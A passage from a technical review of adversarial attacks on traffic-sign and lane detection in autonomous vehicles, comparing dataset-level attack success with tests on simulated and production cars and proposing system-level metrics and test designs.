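Comparing the last two rows shows the effect of dataset size, and comparing the middle two shows the effect of class count. The first two rows have the same number of classes and images, so any remaining difference between them must come from the photographs, the sign designs or how the images are distributed among the classes. To limit differences in distribution, every version should contain the same number of stop signs.

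A tester can reduce GTSRB to 5,467 images by keeping either all 30 pictures of about 182 signs or about four pictures of each of the 1,307 signs in the training set. The second version has far more variety. Running both would show whether the number of pictures or the number of physical signs matters more.

At least four architectures should be trained on every version: LISA-CNN, GTSRB-CNN, CNN-STN and a general classifier such as ResNet18. With five random starts for each pairing of architecture and version, that makes 80 small networks. All of them should have the same training settings and number of parameter updates. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, label smoothing, which discourages overconfident answers, reduced one network's accuracy under attack by up to 18.71 points on GTSRB and by 37.83 points on LISA. Pavlitska and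 colleagues used label smoothing for all their networks, so their results might differ without it.

The stop sign is the best sign to attack, because its design is the same in both datasets. The tester can photograph about 100 stop signs that appear in neither dataset and use the same photographs for every network. With 100 signs, the test would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 40% and 60%. The tester should include only signs that all the networks recognise without an attack, and report how many signs this rule excludes.

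For targeted attacks, the tester should try every wrong label and publish the success rate for each. When comparing the 16-class and 43-class versions, the tester should average over only the 15 wrong labels that both share. The tester should also run each attack at several patch sizes or values of ε, so that at least some success rates fall well between 0% and 100%.

If the attack becomes much more successful when GTSRB shrinks to LISA's size, this supports the explanation that Pavlitska and colleagues gave for their printed signs. If the success rate rises only when the number of classes is also cut, the class count is the likelier cause. If the rate on GTSRB stays far below the rate on LISA after both changes, the cause lies in the pictures, and the next step is to match the two datasets for blur, brightness and original sign size. The answer may again differ between networks, as it did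 for CNN-STN, so the tester should publish each network's results before averaging them.

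## Checking dataset results against real cars

A car may stop at a stop sign even if its detector misses the sign in most frames, because one good view can be enough. Few researchers check whether an attack still works on the whole driving system. *SoK* covers 53 papers, mostly from 2017 to 2021, which contain 54 attacks and 9 defences. Of these 63 works, 90.5% tested a component such as the object detector, and 25.4% (16 works) tested the whole driving system, in simulation or with a real vehicle. For camera-based object detection, the most studied component, the share with a system test was 7.4%. In drone security, the share for attacks was 100%.

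One reason for the gap is that a research vehicle costs about $250,000. *SoK* therefore tested three published stop-sign attacks in a driving simulator, at five speeds from 10 to 30 mph and in nine combinations of light and weather. One of them, ShapeShifter, hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres, but it made the car run the stop line only at 10 mph. The other two never made the car run the line, mainly because the tracker had registered the sign from farther away and kept it. The simulator's detection results had an average correlation of 0.75 with those from 20 real drives towards a ShapeShifter sign. This supports the realism of the simulated images, but the comparison didn't test the simulated braking.

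### Printed signs and one production car

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, attacked the speed-limit recognition of a production car without any access to its software. They computed the signs on surrogates trained with GTSRB and used a television screen to choose which ones to print:

1. They trained two surrogate classifiers on GTSRB's speed-limit signs.
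2. They computed about 1,500 altered signs, using EOT. A penalty on colour kept the changes grey, so that they looked like wear or sun damage.
3. They showed the signs on the screen, photographed them from 7 to 15 metres away at various angles, and ran a different classifier on the photographs.
4. They kept about 100 signs that fooled this classifier in more than 90% of the views in which it read the unaltered sign correctly. From these they picked a smaller set by hand and printed it at full size.

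They then drove the car around a test track in the Negev desert at 30 to 70 km/h, for several laps at different times of day, and read the recognised speed limits from the car's internal data network. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs did so on almost every lap.

The 40% success rate applies only to signs that had passed the selection. The team printed a few dozen at most, so the successful ones make up roughly 1% of the 1,500 designs, although some of the rejected designs might have worked too. A patient attacker can make the same selection with a television and a camera, so the rate is realistic for that attacker, but it is a poor estimate of how often a typical GTSRB attack would transfer to a car.

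Results also depend on the scoring rules. Some signs made the recognition system freeze for about a minute, which Morgulis and colleagues counted as a successful attack. They counted no reaction from the car as a failure, because ignoring an altered sign is a reasonable defence. In a test of hiding attacks, no reaction would be a success.

### Thirty combinations on four cars

Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test on four 2023 and 2024 car models from popular brands in the United States. They chose three hiding attacks, RP2, FTE and SIB (2019), whose printed signs had fooled other detection models in the original papers. None of the original code had been published, so the team rebuilt all three attacks. On the original surrogate models, the rebuilt RP2 succeeded in 60.5% of cases (compared with 63.5% in the original paper), SIB in 84.5% (compared with 60.5%) and FTE in 98.7% (compared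 with 98.8%).

The team computed each attack on two surrogate detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, trained on MS-COCO for stop signs and on ARTS for 25 mph signs. One car, C2, recognises both signs, and the other three recognise one each. The five car-sign pairs, three attacks and two surrogates gave 30 combinations.

The researchers put the printed signs on the roof of a parking structure and drove towards them from about 50 metres away at 5 mph, three times for each combination. The cars had to rely on their cameras because no map could contain these temporary signs. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, before passing a stop sign or just after passing a speed-limit sign. All four cars displayed the unaltered signs in every control run.

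| Car | Sign | Surrogate's training data | Keeps a sign in memory | Combinations that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | MS-COCO | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | Stop | MS-COCO | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2 | 25 mph | ARTS | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | 25 mph | ARTS | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | 25 mph | ARTS | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Two combinations succeeded in all three runs and the other 28 never did, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported an average transfer rate of 51.6%. The two figures measure different things, because the papers tested research models and mostly counted frames, whereas the car test counted whole drives past a sign.

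The ranking of the attacks changed as well. FTE had the highest transfer rate in the original papers, 89.8%, and its inventors had also reported success on one unnamed car. It failed on all four cars here. RP2 had the lowest rate, 18.9%, yet its patch computed on Faster R-CNN hid the stop sign from C2 every time. The other success was SIB computed on YOLOv5. A low transfer rate between research models therefore does not guarantee that a production car will resist the attack.

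Both successes involved stop signs and surrogates trained on MS-COCO. We can't tell whether the speed-limit attacks failed because of the sign, the ARTS images or the cars' software, since the sign and the surrogate's dataset always changed together. Testing stop-sign patches computed on a second dataset would help separate the causes.

The team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, although the team tested one model from each of four brands. It also assumes that all models of a brand use the same system.

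### Signs that stay in the car's memory

While investigating why so many attacks failed, the researchers found that three of the cars store a detected sign by its location. They call this spatial memorisation. A tracker usually drops an object within about three seconds of losing it, but these cars kept a sign until they had driven past the place where they detected it.

To test this, the team parked the car, held up a normal sign at the roadside for one or three seconds and took it away. They drove past the spot 20, 40 or 60 seconds later. C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if the sign were still there in every run, even after a one-second display and a 60-second wait, while C1 never did.

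This memory makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and one detection is enough to store it. A hiding attack has to work all ten times. If it works 90% of the time at each chance, its overall success rate is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

An appearing attack has to work only once. If it works just 10% of the time at each chance, its overall success rate is

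$$1-(1-0.1)^{10} \approx 0.65$$

The attack that looks nine times stronger in single frames is therefore only about half as likely to succeed over the whole approach. The requirements are reversed for defences, since a defence against hiding attacks may need to restore only one detection, while a defence against appearing attacks has to stop every false detection.

The outcome of an attack that changes one sign into another depends on whether a new reading replaces the one the car has stored. If it doesn't, the attack has to work when the car first detects the sign from far away. If it does, a speed-limit attack has to work in the last readings before the car passes the sign. The study didn't test either case.

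But memory can't explain all the failures. All six attacks on C1 failed, even though it has no such memory. C2 does have this memory, and it was the only car that any attack fooled.

### From single frames to a complete approach

Wang and colleagues (2024) turned this reasoning into two scores, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks. Let d be the distance over which the model can detect the sign, v the car's speed and t the shortest detection that the car will remember. The tester divides d into n equal ranges and measures the success rate per frame, f, in each:

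$$\mathrm{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(f_{HA}^{i}\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}, \qquad \mathrm{SysAA} = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-f_{AA}^{i}\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

The exponent is the number of chances the car has in each range. If a hiding attack never works in the first half of the approach and always works in the second, its average success rate over all frames is 50%, but its SysHA is 0% because the car stores the sign in the first half. An appearing attack with the same rates has a SysAA of 100%.

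The team recalculated the results of the three hiding attacks for speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. The white-box columns show results on each attack's original victim detector, and the transfer columns show averages over six other detectors.

| Attack | White-box, per frame | White-box, SysHA | Transfer, per frame | Transfer, SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
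| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

SIB also has an appearing version, whose SysAA was 87.6% in the white-box test and 64.2% in the transfer test. Measured per frame, the hiding version had looked about three times as strong as the appearing version in the white-box test. Improvements to an attack can also look less valuable under the new scores. Nesting a small pattern inside a larger one, so that the sign works at both short and long range, raised an appearing attack's per-frame success by 22% on average but raised its SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%.

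#### Weak points of the new scores

The scores depend heavily on t, which nobody has measured precisely. The parked-car test showed that one second is enough, but the cars may need less. With the published rates for RP2 at 30 mph, SysHA is about 15% if the car needs one second and about 2% if it needs half a second. The team averaged over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second, so the 6.6% partly reflects that choice.

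Multiplying the rates also assumes that the chances are independent, but attacks on successive frames of one sign tend to succeed or fail together. If all ten chances in the earlier example did so, the overall rates would stay at 90% for the hiding attack and 10% for the appearing attack, compared with 35% and 65% for independent chances. The true rates probably lie between these values.

The car tests suggest that the dependence is strong. If every combination had a 12.6% chance of success in each run, which is the average SysHA for transfer, all three runs would agree in only about 20 of the 30 combinations, but they agreed in all 30. Success seems to have depended mainly on the particular car, sign and patch. The similarity between 12.6% and the observed 6.67% is therefore weak evidence that memory caused the failures, though the team takes it as support for that explanation.

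A tester who has video of each approach can check whether it contains an unbroken run of detections lasting at least t, instead of multiplying averages, which assumes independence. A hiding attack succeeds if there is no such run, and an appearing attack succeeds if there is at least one. The tester should try several values of t, unless tests on the actual car have established the right one.

#### A newer test of appearing attacks

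A test from November 2025 fits the prediction that appearing attacks work well on cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a trial of an attack called DiffSign on the sign-recognition systems of two production vehicle brands. The researchers drove past each false sign ten times on a sunny afternoon, with the sign either in front of the car or off to the side. The display showed a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" sign in 97% of all runs.

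Between runs, they moved the car away from the site and made sure its memory was clear. Otherwise, a single success could carry over into later runs and inflate the success rate. Tests of hiding attacks need the same precaution, because a normal sign left in the car's memory from a control run could make the next attack appear to fail.

### From a missed sign to a missed stop

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) combined real footage with a simulated car to test whether the car would brake, which a dashboard display doesn't show. They filmed printed stop signs outdoors from 45 to 4 metres away and measured how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance ranges. In the simulator, they randomly discarded detections of the sign to match those rates, then let the tracking, planning and control software drive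 the car. They counted an attack as successful if the car crossed the stop line.

The tests covered five pairs of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed. The attacks succeeded in about 45% of frames on average but never made the car cross the stop line at speeds where it stopped properly without an attack. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to brake. Between 15 and 20 metres from the stop sign, YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames under the SIB attack, which was enough for the tracker to keep it.

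Part of the 45% comes from counting signs that the detector would have missed without a patch. The clearest case is RP2 against YOLOv2, with a reported success rate of 71.2%. Without a patch, YOLOv2 missed the sign in 66.4% of cases, averaged over the nine ranges, and never detected it beyond 20 metres. The patch therefore added only about five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 detected the patched sign slightly more often than the normal one.

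The same figures appear in the later paper's results by distance, which showed RP2 succeeding almost every time beyond 20 metres. Those successes are failures of the detector, and excluding them lowers RP2's white-box average from 56.8% to about 35%. SysHA's average hardly changes, because multiplying by a rate of 100% has no effect.

#### Designing an attack for the whole car

Wang and colleagues (2023) then asked whether a better attack could make the car miss the stop. They noticed that earlier attacks had trained their patches on signs of all sizes equally, although a camera on a moving car sees small signs far more often than large ones. A sign of real width L at distance D appears s = fL/D pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. At constant speed, the car covers the same distance between any two frames, so the share of frames in which the sign has width s is

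$$p(s) \propto \left|\frac{dD}{ds}\right| = \frac{fL}{s^2} \propto \frac{1}{s^2}$$

A car approaching a sign at constant speed records twice as many frames in which the sign is 30 to 60 pixels wide as frames in which it is 60 to 120 pixels wide. The researchers chose sign sizes according to this relationship. They also restricted the optimisation to the distances that matter for stopping, from where the sign first becomes detectable to where the car has to start braking.

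| Attack and victim | Speed | Stop-line violations, original | Stop-line violations, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The violation rate rose from 0% to about 72% on average, while the success rate per frame rose by only 17 to 21 points. A modest gain in per-frame success can decide whether the car stops, if it comes at the right distance. Combining the two changes mattered, since the new size distribution alone raised the violation rate by about 20 points and the restricted range alone by about 28. The 10% result for YOLOv5 at 25 mph also required an extra smoothing term in the optimisation.

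The zeros in the third column also depend on how hard the simulated car brakes. They were obtained with braking of about 6 m/s², which stops the car from 35 mph in about 20 metres. At 3.4 m/s², the car needs about 36 metres, and the original FTE attack caused violations in 20% of runs when the tracker dropped a sign after six missed frames and in 50% when it dropped a sign after five.

Not all of the original attacks failed. A printed T-shirt that hides a pedestrian led to collisions in about 47% of runs on average, and the redesigned version raised this to 82%. The results don't include a collision rate for an ordinary T-shirt, so some of these collisions might have happened without the attack.

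Discarding detections at random brings back the independence problem. If a detector misses half of all frames at random, the chance of missing six particular frames in a row is 1.6%. If misses come in long runs, as they probably do on a real road, that chance could be close to 50%. The simulation therefore probably understates the danger from attacks with moderate success rates. Replaying the recorded detections in their original order would be more realistic.

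### Lane scores and lane keeping

Lane detection has a similar gap between the usual scores and what the car does. In the TuSimple benchmark, accuracy is the share of points on a lane line that the model places within 20 pixels of the correct position. The F1 score counts a whole line as correct if at least 85% of its points are within that distance. *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato and Chen, 2022) points out that both scores treat near and far points alike, although near points matter more for steering. The scores also give the lines of a neighbouring lane the same weight as those of the car's own lane.

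The two researchers compared these scores with how far a simulated car strays from the middle of its lane:

$$\text{E2E-LD} = \max_{t \leq T_E} |L_t - C_t|$$

Here L is the car's sideways position at time t, C is the centre of the lane, and T_E is the length of the test. The test is closed-loop because software redraws each recorded frame to match the car's new position. The researchers ran it on four types of lane model, using TuSimple and an extended version of comma2k19 to which they had added lane labels. The attack used a road patch that looks like dirt.

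Under attack, accuracy and F1 had almost no correlation with how far the car deviated from the lane centre (at most 0.08, not statistically significant). In one example, the patch badly disrupted the lane lines detected by the SCNN model, while PolyLaneNet's stayed close to the real ones. SCNN still had the higher accuracy, so ranking the two models by accuracy would have favoured the one that kept the car farther from the lane centre.

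The result without an attack is harder to interpret. Sato and Chen report correlations of −0.55 or stronger between the usual scores and the deviation, and conclude that better scores may go with worse driving. Taken literally, a negative correlation means that higher scores go with smaller deviations, and so with better driving. Their conclusion follows only if they first turned the scores into error rates, so readers should check the sign before quoting this figure.

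They also propose a less demanding score that needs only a single frame. The first steering command comes from the model's lane lines, and the simulated car then follows the true lane centre. The score is the largest deviation divided by the number of steps. Its correlation with the full closed-loop result was always at least 0.38. A correlation of 0.38 explains only about 14% of the variation, so the score is better suited to comparisons during training than to a final claim about safety.

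### How much danger the car tests show

These tests may suggest that dataset results exaggerate the danger, since 28 of the 30 combinations failed on real cars and success rates were also lower on REAP's photographed signs. But a single reliable attack on a production car could still be danger enough. C2 missed the stop sign in all six runs with the two successful patches, and the attackers had used only public data and rebuilt versions of published methods.

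The 6.67% is a share of combinations, so it doesn't estimate how many cars are vulnerable. At least one patch worked on one of the four cars, and only two of the four recognise stop signs. An attacker interested in a particular model could rent it and try several patches, as Morgulis and colleagues did with their printed signs. Testing all 14 signs three times took the Wang team a little over two hours per car. The low average should therefore not reassure a manufacturer whose own model is the one that fails. The team reported its findings to all four manufacturers.

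The failure on C2 is still less serious than a missed stop. The researchers recorded what the car displayed, and a driver watching the road can see a stop sign with a patch on it. The danger would be greater in a car that brakes automatically for stop signs, but the display test doesn't show how such a car would behave.

Driving at 5 mph probably made the hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. At that speed, the car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, compared with about three seconds at 35 mph. Suppose a car needs one second to store a sign and an attack has a 90% chance of working in each second. If the seconds are independent, the attack succeeds on about 9% of approaches at 5 mph and 71% at 35 mph. The low speed has the opposite effect on appearing attacks, because the car has more time to make the one false detection the attacker needs.

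All the runs took place on sunny afternoons, so they provide no evidence about rain or darkness. Three successes in three runs are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%. The team named five possible car models but didn't reveal which four it tested or which one was C2. Withholding the names protects the manufacturers, but it prevents other researchers from repeating the test or checking whether a software update has fixed the fault.

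Domeke et al. and the University of Florida team also tested attacks with real vehicles in 2026, but neither measured how often a production car misses an altered sign at normal speed. Testers could measure this by repeating the stop-sign runs on a closed track at 25 to 35 mph, clearing the car's memory between runs, and recording both the display and the braking.
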